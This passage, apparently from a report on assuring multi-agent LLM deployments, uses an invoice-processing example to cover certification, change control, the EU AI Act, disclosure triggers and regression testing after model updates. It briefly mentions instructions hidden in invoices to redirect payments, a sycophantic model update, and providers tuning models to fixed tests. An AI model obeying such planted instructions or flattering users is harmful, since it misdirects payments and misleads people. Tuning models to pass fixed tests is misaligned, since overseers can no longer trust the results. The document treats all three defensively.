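Earlier evidence still counts after a change only under strong conditions. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby asks for properties that engineers can evaluate at each part's interface and that combine into properties of the whole. He also requires that no path connect the parts except the known interfaces, even when a part is faulty or malicious. His *Compositional Assurance* lists paths that engineers might miss, including shared resources, faults and the equipment that both parts control.

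The invoice agents have such paths too, because they share a supplier database and a quota for querying it. The company can deal with these by giving each agent its own permissions and quota. Aircraft engineers similarly give each program a fixed share of a computer's time and memory, so the programs don't have to limit their own use.

Text is a harder problem because the thrust reverser receives a number, while the checking agent may receive a remark about the scan. That remark can sound confident or contain an instruction that a criminal hid in the invoice, and both would arrive through a known interface. The company could cut the remark and pass on only fixed fields, including a yes/no field for doubt. The checker would then lose possibly useful information, and the meaning of "yes" would still depend on A's model.

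Reusing earlier evidence also requires access to the changed part. In modular certification, as Rushby describes it in *Modular Certification Research Activities*, the software arrives with its qualification data. Change impact analysis, which aviation engineers carry out before modifying approved software, requires even more access, because the engineers need the source code and a record of which code implements which requirement. They trace the change through the program's data, sequence of operations, timing and requirements, then retest the affected areas and keep the earlier results for the rest.

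The invoice company has neither for A's model, and even A has no record that links particular weights to particular requirements. The company can still analyze what happens outside the model by tracing where each of A's outputs goes. It can find, for instance, that the due date affects when a payment leaves but not who receives it. It then has to use a test in place of analysis for the model itself.

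A report from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) similarly suggests that building a safety case in modules can limit how much of it needs revalidation after "anticipated system changes". The limit needs its own justification, such as an argument that the system keeps the modules from interfering with one another. The invoice company can anticipate that A will replace its model, but not what the new model will do differently.

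Even good records from a supplier may not be enough. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, doubted that standards-based certification is credible when a company outsources development. He preferred to start from explicit goals and combine formal proofs with other evidence. Under this approach, the invoice company would prove that its own software enforces the payment limit and test whatever depends on the models.

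### Updates trained to preserve correct answers

Developers could also make updates that cause fewer regressions. Machine learning researchers call the share of cases that regress the "negative flip rate" (*r* in the earlier formula). In 2021, researchers at Amazon proposed positive-congruent training to reduce this rate in image classifiers. They trained the new model to match the old one's outputs, giving the most weight to images the old model had classified correctly.

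Apple researchers applied a similar idea to language models in *MUSCLE* (2024). They gave the new version a compatibility adapter, a component trained to bring its answers on a task closer to the old version's. The table shows how much the adapter reduced negative flips compared with an ordinary update.

| Update | Task | Reduction in negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Classification | 40% |
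| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | Classification | 39% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Mathematics | 29% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | Classification | 1–5% |

For the Llama and Vicuna updates, accuracy also rose by up to 7%. The method helped much less when the new version was far better than the old one. In an update from Phi 1, which solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, the adapter removed just 2% of the negative flips and lowered accuracy.

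These are relative reductions. If an ordinary update caused regressions on 100 of the invoice company's 2,000 test invoices, a 40% reduction would leave 60, which the company would still have to find. A compatible update is therefore a reason to expect fewer test failures, but a weaker reason to skip the tests.

The models in these experiments are several generations old, but the idea is still in use. In 2026, Xie and colleagues trained a replacement agent to imitate the old one and measured how closely the two agents' messages matched. This measure suits a multi-agent deployment better than the negative flip rate does, because a correct answer in unfamiliar wording can still confuse the next agent.

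Only somebody who can train the new model can use these methods. A deployer that runs a model with published weights could train an adapter on its own invoices. For a rented model, developer A would have to do the training, and A serves customers with thousands of different tasks. A could preserve correct answers on common tasks, but it would not know which invoice readings mattered to the company.

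A also has reasons not to try. Compatibility adds work to every update and conflicts with the purpose of some. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 was meant to change how the model answered distressed users, so behaving like the old version in those conversations would have been a fault. Developers also compete on large improvements, and MUSCLE worked worst when the improvement was large. But many companies in Marshall's survey needed weeks of engineering to replace a model. A developer whose updates required less work from customers could retire old models sooner and with fewer complaints, which is probably the best commercial argument for compatibility.

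### Changes that the US regulator approves in advance

Regulators of medical devices have a different way to avoid starting again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance of August 2025, the plan should describe:

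- the modifications the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

Once the FDA has approved the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan describes without a new submission for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

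Under the plan, the approval and a method for producing new evidence carry over after a change. The manufacturer can't rely on old test results for a modified device, because the method includes validation. The plan is still useful because the manufacturer settles what to test and who has to agree before the change happens, and those decisions can otherwise cause much of the delay afterward.

A change by an outside supplier fits this arrangement poorly. A manufacturer that builds a device on developer A's model can't describe A's next modification or how A will develop it. The manufacturer could pin a snapshot and write a plan to adopt A's next snapshot if it passes specified tests. The FDA would then have to judge whether those tests alone describe the modification specifically enough. If the device instead calls an alias, A's update reaches patients before anyone has validated it, so the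 manufacturer can't follow its own plan.

The invoice company doesn't need FDA approval, but it could use the same idea. Its finance director could agree in advance that a new snapshot may go into use once it passes certain tests, but that a new tool or a higher payment limit always needs a fresh decision.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a similar distinction for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Schnurr (2026) explains the relevant articles in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's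 intended purpose. A system changed in this way needs a new assessment under Article 43(4). For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced paragraph 3 of Article 43 and left paragraph 4 unchanged. The rules do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its version of October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first group covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Ordinary invoice processing appears to fall outside these areas, so the invoice company would probably not have these duties, but a company that used three agents to screen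 job applicants would.

Some earlier evidence can still count even after a substantial modification. Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the European Commission's guidance on product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. With a retrained language model, it is again difficult to show which aspects are unaffected.

In one of Schnurr's examples, which is close to a supplier's update, a vendor sells a retailer a system that ranks job applicants, then replaces its general-purpose model with a newer version, significantly affecting the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write that assessment. A vendor that lists "newer versions of the underlying model" as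 a planned change could hope to avoid reassessment, although a phrase that covers every future model would give a regulator little to assess.

The definition depends on what a change does and whether the provider foresaw it, so it can cover a change that comes from an outside supplier. Who would have to act is less clear. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this might make developer A responsible for a hiring product it has never heard of, because it retrained a model that the product uses. Holding the product's own provider responsible seems more sensible, since that company chose the model and could have pinned it. Schnurr leaves how updates to a model relate to the systems built on it as an open question for the Commission's AI Office, which was preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

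The responsible company also has to learn of the change. Schnurr found few rules in the Act on how companies in the supply chain should notify one another of modifications. The 2026 amendments help a little. Article 25(4) now explicitly requires suppliers of AI models to agree in writing with a high-risk system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The requirement exempts many suppliers of free, open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The amended paragraph doesn't specifically mention notice of updates, but a provider could reasonably argue that it can't comply without such notice. A small firm may still struggle to get more than A's standard terms.

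The rules fit a chain of systems worst. Schnurr describes a hospital with four high-risk AI systems from different vendors, each assessed separately. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Another uses that estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give. A third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward, and the alarm system's output helps to allocate beds. The vendor of the risk estimator then recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. A change control plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" score now means something different, and the anaesthetic and alarm systems may receive inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them.

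The hospital's chain may therefore be less safe even though every vendor has followed the rules. An assume-guarantee contract would have exposed the problem if the alarm system's vendor had written down what it assumed about the scores. Schnurr's case is hypothetical, and he asks for guidance on it rather than proposing a rule. As a possible safeguard against many small updates that add up to a large one, he suggests periodically reassessing their combined effect. A hospital could do the same across its four systems, but this would require more assessments.

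### Triggers for disclosure

All these methods would work better if developers had to report changes by clearer criteria than "substantial". Abraham and Bucknall scored providers' disclosure practices and then proposed three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty for the provider.

| Trigger | Examples of what would set it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation, and possibly a review of who counts as the provider under the AI Act |
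| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a threshold, or the model follows required output formats more or less often | Updated documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the provider knows when it has edited a system prompt or a setting. It would have covered the lower reasoning effort that Anthropic set for Claude Code in March 2026. If OpenAI had served the June 2023 version of GPT-4 under the old name, the drift trigger could have caught that it had stopped giving its answers in the requested lower case.

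Retraining isn't on the list of components, so new weights create a duty only if they change something the provider measures. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, might not have set off the drift trigger unless the fixed prompts included conversations in which a model could flatter the user. Providers could close this gap by treating every change of weights as a component change.

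Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They leave open which behaviours should count, a choice that depends on values as much as on measurement. They warn that providers may tune their models to the fixed tests while behaviour the tests don't cover drifts. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this risk but not remove it. The proposal suits hosted models best, because anyone downstream can alter a model with published weights and no single provider controls what runs.

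Outsiders would also need permission to check, because several developers' terms restrict benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore pair the triggers with a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors, academics and others who work on governance. They suggest limiting it to non-commercial work, which could exclude a company that tests its own invoice agents. They expect providers to resist the triggers because of the costs and the exposure to audits, but note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules on disclosing changes and re-evaluating products.

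If A disclosed the update, the invoice company would at least no longer be relying on the March results without knowing that the model had changed. It could then check which clauses of its agents' contracts depend on A's output. But A's thresholds would apply to measurements of its own model on its own prompts, so an update could stay below all of them and still produce errors that B's checker misses.

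## Retesting a deployment whose models keep changing

The March results stop covering the invoice deployment once a model changes, so developers A, B and C determine how often the company needs new ones. Engineers use regression tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. For a single program, they can rerun every old test or only the ones that use the changed code. A company that rents its models can't see what changed inside them, so it can't select tests this way, and another model may change before the company finishes testing.

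### Regression testing for systems of systems

Bertolino, De Angelis and Lonetti, in *Governing Regression Testing in Systems of Systems*, found almost no research on this problem and proposed a definition. Suppose engineers have validated a system of systems *S* with a set of tests *T*, and a change then turns *S* into *S*′. Regression testing means validating *S*′ with a set of tests *T*′ derived from *T*. Four kinds of evolution call for it:

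- A constituent changes, for example through a new release or a new configuration.
- The whole begins to use functions of a constituent that it did not use before, so *T* needs additional tests.
- A constituent joins or leaves, which may disturb the connections between the others.
- A constituent has to keep serving its own purposes outside the whole, and its work for the whole might interfere with them.

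A's June update is a change in a constituent. If the company started sending A's model handwritten delivery notes, it would be using a new function and would need new tests, even though no developer had changed anything. The last kind of change hardly matters here, since one customer's invoices are unlikely to affect what A's model does for anyone else.

Bertolino and colleagues also distinguish four levels of testing. Tests generally cost more to write and maintain towards the bottom of the table.

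| Level | What the tests check | Example from the invoice deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The internal behaviour of one constituent | A's model reads amounts correctly |
| Integration | Whether constituents can communicate | The checking agent can open the extraction agent's record |
| Contract | Whether each constituent keeps its promises to the others | The checking agent answers within ten minutes |
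| End-to-end | Whether the whole achieves its purpose | The right supplier receives the right amount once |

Rerunning every test after each change soon becomes impractical, so one framework selects tests as it goes. Agents post their changes on a shared bulletin board. A monitor reads the board and picks a starting point in a graph of test dependencies. The result of each test then determines the next. For example, if two agents fail to exchange a record, the next tests examine each agent separately.

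The framework assumes that constituents announce their changes. Bertolino and colleagues consider this reasonable for acknowledged and collaborative systems, and they exclude virtual ones, which nobody coordinates. The invoice company has an acknowledged system, but A posts only the changes it chooses to disclose. The company would have to test for unannounced changes itself and add them to the board. Bertolino and colleagues had also only proposed the framework and had yet to evaluate it.

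### Owners who will not wait

Protecting a validated configuration by holding back every update until the combined system passes its tests rarely works in US defence. Dahmann, Rebovich and colleagues explained why in *Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2010). The owner of each system has other users waiting for the upgrade, and often bundles changes for them with changes for the combined system. Once the upgrade has passed the owner's tests, the owner doesn't want to delay it until other systems are ready, and is even less willing to stop it because a test of the combined system went badly. Those owners at least belonged to the same department, whereas Developer A has far less reason to wait for one company that processes invoices.

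Some defence programmes instead use a "bus stop" schedule, in which the whole system has fixed delivery dates and engineers test whatever has arrived by each date. An owner who misses one date delivers at the next, typically three months later. Dahmann and colleagues quote the department's own guidance, which warns that the schedule can interfere with certification, especially for safety or for the ability of systems to work together. Engineers may then have to test much or all of the system before any single part goes into service, probably because a certificate covers a particular combination of parts and each stop can produce a new combination.

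A, B and C won't release updates on the invoice company's schedule, but the company can set its own schedule by pinning snapshots. It could keep the same snapshots between fixed dates, then test and adopt all the replacements together. If a developer gives only 60 days' notice of retirement, the dates can't be three months apart, because a snapshot whose notice came just after one date would be retired a month before the next. The company would need to test replacements at least every two months, or plan around the tentative retirement dates that Anthropic, for one, publishes much earlier.

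Adopting three new models together takes only one round of testing if every test passes, but if one fails, the company has to work out which model or combination caused the failure. *Continuous Integration Test and Evaluation Concept of Operations* (Fisher, Jimenez and colleagues, 2026) favors small, frequent tests for a similar reason, which is that risk builds up during long gaps between tests. The paper relies on digital models of military hardware because assembling the real equipment is slow. The invoice company can call all three of its models at any hour, so it can follow this advice much more easily.

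Defence engineers also decide what to test by risk. NDIA, a US defence industry association, reported on 2011 work that judged full testing after every change "difficult and costly, if not impossible" for a large system of systems. It recommended tracing each planned change to the other systems it could affect and testing the whole system only where there was a risk. Its example of a change that might not need a whole-system test was a sensor whose data improve in quality but keep the same format and volume. That exemption would be dangerous for the invoice company. In the earlier calculation, a better extractor with an unchanged format tripled the number of uncaught errors, because its confident wording led the checker to accept more of them.

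### How long a validated configuration lasts

The models' rates of change add up to λ, the rate for the whole configuration. Chauvin and colleagues recorded large suspected changes at an average rate of 0.86 a year in their monitoring. If each of five models changes at that rate, λ is 4.3 changes a year, or one every 85 days.

How much of the year the configuration is validated also depends on how long a retest takes. Suppose the company notices every change at once and starts a revalidation that lasts *R* years, and that a further change makes it start again. The configuration is then validated at a given moment only if nothing has changed during the previous *R* years. If changes arrive at random, the probability of this is

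validated share of the time = e^(−λ*R*)

| Models | Changes a year | Average gap | Share validated, 1-day retest | 14-day retest | 30-day retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 141 days | 99% | 91% | 81% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 85 days | 99% | 85% | 70% |
| 12 | 10.3 | 35 days | 97% | 67% | 43% |

With twelve models, a new change would interrupt 57% of attempts at a 30-day retest. Including restarts, the company would need 47 days on average to complete a retest.

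These figures assume that the models change independently, at a steady average rate, and that every change requires a full retest. The rate is uncertain. Among the providers Chauvin and colleagues monitored, it ranged from no detected changes at OpenAI to 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks AI. In a deployment of five models at the Fireworks rate, one would change every 33 days on average. The average rate also excludes changes too small to trigger an alarm.

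Agents that share an endpoint count as one, because a change to it affects them all. A deployment with five agents on two endpoints would have 1.7 changes a year and, with a 14-day retest, would be validated 94% of the time. Even separate endpoints may not be independent if one provider runs them on the same software.

The least realistic assumption is that the company notices every change immediately. Any delay in noticing adds to *R*, so a deployment of five models with a 14-day retest and a 30-day delay would be validated only 60% of the time.

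If the models are truly pinned, the configuration lasts until the first of them retires. A configuration with three snapshots that retire in September, November and February must change by September. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put model lifetimes at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a commercial system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly to support call-centre staff, and says that its makers must replace the model about once a year.

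At that pace, five pinned models with staggered retirement dates would need five replacements a year, slightly more than the 4.3 changes in the calculation. The company would still be much better off with pinning, because it could test each replacement while the old model was in service. If every retest fitted within the notice period, the deployment could stay validated all year. Retirements may also coincide. OpenAI scheduled six models for shutdown on 23 October 2026, including GPT-4 and o4-mini, so a deployer that used several of them could test all the replacements together.

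### Three thousand clean runs

A retest can be quick if the company is satisfied with weak evidence. Suppose the deployment fails on a share *p* of cases. The probability of no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives such a clean result a 5% chance solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and it needs them again after each change. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs and two raise it to about 6,300.

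Many good configurations would not pass. If the true failure rate were 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be only 22%. The deployment would have a 90% chance of passing only if it failed no more than about once in 28,000 cases.

The test cases also have to include situations where the deployment could fail. If the company is checking for double payments and one invoice in a hundred is a repeat, a test on 3,000 ordinary invoices includes only about 30 repeats. Even if the deployment handled all 30 correctly, that would be consistent with it paying nearly 10% of repeats. The company could learn much more by submitting 3,000 deliberate repeats, with the small differences suppliers introduce when they resend a bill.

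The cost varies widely with the kind of agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts a complex agent's run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 3,000 runs would cost $15,000 to $45,000. The 7,605 runs in the paper's own experiments cost $227, or about three cents each, and at that price 3,000 runs would cost $90. The invoice agents' tasks are short, so their cost is probably closer to the lower figure. Determining the correct outcome for each invoice could cost more than running the models. If a clerk needs five minutes per invoice, 3,000 invoices take 250 hours.

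Detecting a large decline takes far fewer runs than establishing a low failure rate. Bhardwaj calculates that about 100 runs of a scenario are enough to detect a fall of ten percentage points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. He recommends three verdicts, which are pass, fail, and "inconclusive" when the evidence could support either. He also recommends checking the evidence after each run and stopping as soon as it is strong enough, which reduced the number of runs by 78% in his experiments.

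Early stopping mostly helps the invoice company reject bad configurations sooner. A configuration that mishandles 3% of invoices makes its first error after about 33 invoices on average, and the company can stop there if it allows no errors. A good configuration still has to complete all 3,000 runs.

Reused invoices can provide weaker evidence than the same number of new ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* points out that the best prompt depends on the model, so a fair test of a new model may require a new prompt. If the company adjusts its prompt until the deployment processes the test invoices correctly, those invoices no longer show how it would handle unseen ones. The company needs a separate set for the final test, and each cycle of adjustment uses up some of those invoices.

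### Versions, monitoring and interfaces

The invoice company prepares for the next retest by first recording what is running. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* recommends storing the model's identifier with every decision, which would let the company find every payment a particular version influenced. The company should also keep the prompts, settings, software versions and raw answers, because a model's behaviour can change while its identifier stays the same.

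As Narayanan and Nagaraj observe, a provider's release is not a change inside the customer's organisation, so ordinary change control won't start a retest. The company could have a retest start automatically when a developer sends a notice, a new model identifier appears or its monitoring raises an alarm. Monitoring with the output-only test by Chauvin and colleagues costs a few dollars a year per model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds the deployer's own changes to these triggers, including edited prompts and major updates to the documents a model can search.

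Interface tests take the least effort to run after an alarm. They check whether each agent's output has the right fields, whether the next agent can read it, and whether tool calls work. The control tutorial advises treating the output format as a fixed contract, because a broken format is more likely than worse reasoning and easier to detect.

A broken interface can distort a test of a new model. Fischer and colleagues found this when they moved their research assistant, MuninAI, to gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer. At first, it answered 46.7% of questions correctly. The software that served the model had added stray markers to about 3% of tool names, which led to malformed calls, and the scoring program had failed to recognise answers in bold type. After they repaired both faults, the score rose to 56.3%, so the first test had understated the model's score by almost ten points.

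Recorded data can reduce the number of agents that have to run. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that records an agent's model and tool calls, then repeats the run with chosen steps live and the others taken from the recording. The tool also checks that each recorded step occurs the expected number of times. Full replays of six recorded failures gave identical results 20 times in a row without calling a model.

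Which recorded outputs the invoice company can reuse depends on which model changed. If developer C updates the payment agent's model, the company can reuse the recorded outputs of the extraction and checking agents, because the update does not affect them. If developer A updates the extraction model, the checking agent has to run live, since its old answers responded to different records. The payment agent also has to run live if the checking agent's answers change. The company would also need to restore the supplier database to its earlier state before each run, or the agents would find the invoices already paid.

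### Whole-system cases

Once the interfaces work, the company can run complete invoices through all three agents. Chishti and colleagues propose a four-step procedure for an update:

1. Write down what behaviour the application can't tolerate, with measurable thresholds.
2. Sort the test cases by type of risk, run each case several times, and record the results with the model and prompt versions.
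3. Compare each group's results with its threshold.
4. If a group fails, change the prompt or workflow or switch to a fallback, and validate again.

They call the comparison a compatibility gate. Grouping the cases prevents a gain on easy invoices from hiding a loss on difficult ones. *CASPER* (2026) also supports grouping related cases, because a single failure may be random and an overall average is too coarse. It proposes a way to find suitable groups automatically.

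For the invoice company, the groups and thresholds might look like this:

| Group | Requirement for acceptance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | No detectable rise in uncaught errors since March |
| Smudged scans | The checker catches at least 90% of wrong readings |
| Repeated bills | No double payment in 3,000 attempts |
| Hidden instructions | No payment to an account that an attacker supplied |
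| Past failures | Correct in every one of several runs |

No finite test can show that a model meets a threshold of zero or 100%. Chishti and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that must produce the right format every time and never violate a security rule. In their own trial, they ran each prompt three to five times, and even five clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 45% on that prompt. A test can also reject a model that meets a less strict threshold. If the requirement is a pass rate above 95% and the true rate is 96%, a test with 100 cases will reject the model 37% of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody has settled how many runs are enough.

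Rerunning the two thousand ordinary invoices from March can still miss a modest rise in errors, so the company might treat a small apparent rise as inconclusive and add cases before it decides.

MuninAI's developers supply a fixed, reusable set of test questions with the software, and a research group can run the whole suite with one command after it changes the model, documents or tools. Fischer and colleagues say this takes a single overnight run for each model. According to the earlier formula, a deployment with five independently changing models would be validated about 99% of the time at that speed.

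The speed comes partly from the small number of questions. The main set has 199, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of 1.5%. Repeated runs differed by up to 3.5 percentage points, and Fischer and colleagues treat smaller differences as noise. This precision is adequate for choosing a research assistant's model but not for confirming that payment errors are below 1%. With one of their models, each question took 157 seconds, so 3,000 questions in sequence would take five and a half days. The invoice company could run many cases at once, within its developers' limits on requests.

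Fischer and colleagues also found a fault in the suite itself. One test measured how many of the assistant's claims were supported by the passages it had read. The test counted only passages returned by tools on a list, and the list was out of date, so many passages were left out. In three runs across two models, the measured benefit of the software was essentially zero. With the list corrected, it was 26 to 34 percentage points. Every run had used the outdated list, so the agreement between them did not confirm the result. A company that keeps its test invoices fixed for comparison therefore still has to update the programs that run and score them.

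Passing such a suite doesn't certify that the answers are right. Fischer and colleagues call their thresholds provisional and unvalidated, and say the thresholds show when results have drifted from an earlier run, not whether a particular answer is trustworthy.

### What the company cannot test alone

The company can test the output of A's model, but it can't examine the training or software that produced it, or test a version before A makes it available. If A changes the model behind an alias without a preview, the company can't test the new model until it is already reading real invoices. In that case, the compatibility gate proposed by Chishti and colleagues can start a repair but can't block the update.

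Test requests may also be handled differently from ordinary work. A test run on a quiet night can easily miss a fault that affects only one of A's servers or appears only when the service is busy. A would have to supply its records of where it sent the company's requests and what was running there.

The problem is greater when another company owns a whole agent. For example, a supplier's billing agent might answer questions about disputed invoices. A customer can't send it thousands of invented disputes without the supplier's consent, because the agent might issue real credit notes. The customer needs a test version from the supplier or a substitute built from past conversations. The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2010) recommends simulated stand-ins for unavailable systems and advises engineers to plan them well in advance. But a stand-in built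 from old conversations will behave like the old agent, so it can't show what the supplier's next update will do.

The guide also warns that owners may be reluctant to share data, and suggests written agreements about access and use. A large customer might obtain a test account, advance notice and a contact who can confirm a change, but a small one will mostly have to monitor the system during operation. Dahmann and colleagues recommend such monitoring for military systems too, because engineers can't reproduce every operating condition in a test. The invoice company could have a clerk compare a random sample of approved invoices with the originals each week, and take a larger sample after any change.

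### Accept, restrict or fall back

After the tests, the company can approve the update for limited use. Dahmann and colleagues describe a US Navy practice of giving users a list of "capabilities and limitations" instead of a single verdict on the whole system. For the invoice deployment, the list might include the findings that A's new model is reliable on typed invoices but that the checker misses too many errors on smudged scans. The company could then accept the update, send smudged scans to a clerk and lower the payment limit until it had more evidence.

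Such restrictions work only if ordinary software can recognise the cases they cover. A program can enforce a payment limit of €1,000, but if the agents have to decide which scans are smudged, the restriction depends on the behaviour the company is trying to contain.

When no restriction is good enough, the company needs a fallback. The Department of Defense guide mentions substitutions planned in advance. Maier's stable intermediate forms serve the same purpose, with clerks in place of some agents. With three independently changing models and a 14-day retest, clerks would have to step in for about 34 days a year, by the earlier formula. A one-day retest would reduce this to less than three days.

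Using another model as the fallback saves this labour but requires more testing. Keeping one spare for each of the company's three models would double the number of models that can change. The company would have eight configurations to validate if it allowed any mixture of originals and spares, or four if it allowed only one substitution at a time. Even four would require 12,000 clean runs, at 3,000 each. Each spare would probably also need its own prompt.

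### Rollback and retirement

Rolling back means returning to the last validated configuration. This works well if the company pinned its models and the old snapshot is still available, because the company can restore the old model name along with the prompts and software that went with it. If a developer has changed a model silently, the company may have no name it can use to request the earlier behaviour.

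A rollback also doesn't recover money already paid. Suppose the company processes 100 invoices a day, and an update raises its rate of wrong payments from 1% to 3%. If the company notices after ten days, it has made about 20 extra wrong payments and has 1,000 invoices to check. It can identify those invoices by the model version stored with each decision.

A customer can't restore a rented model after the provider retires it. *When the Model Retires* notes that many users of ordinary software libraries ignore the warning that support is ending and keep the old copy, but requests to a retired model fail unless the provider redirects them to a successor. The MuninAI group runs models with published weights, so it could keep Qwen3.6 for later comparisons after replacing it in its live service in August 2026. The invoice company can keep only its old model's answers, which it can use to help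 judge a replacement but not to process new invoices.

The notice period therefore has to cover both testing and any return to the old model. With 60 days' notice, a company that takes 30 days to adapt and test the replacement has 30 days to use it on real invoices while it can still go back. Many of the swaps in Marshall's survey would have left less time than that, or none. If a serious fault appears after the retirement date, the company has to repair the new configuration, switch to a spare model that it has already tested, or have clerks process the invoices.
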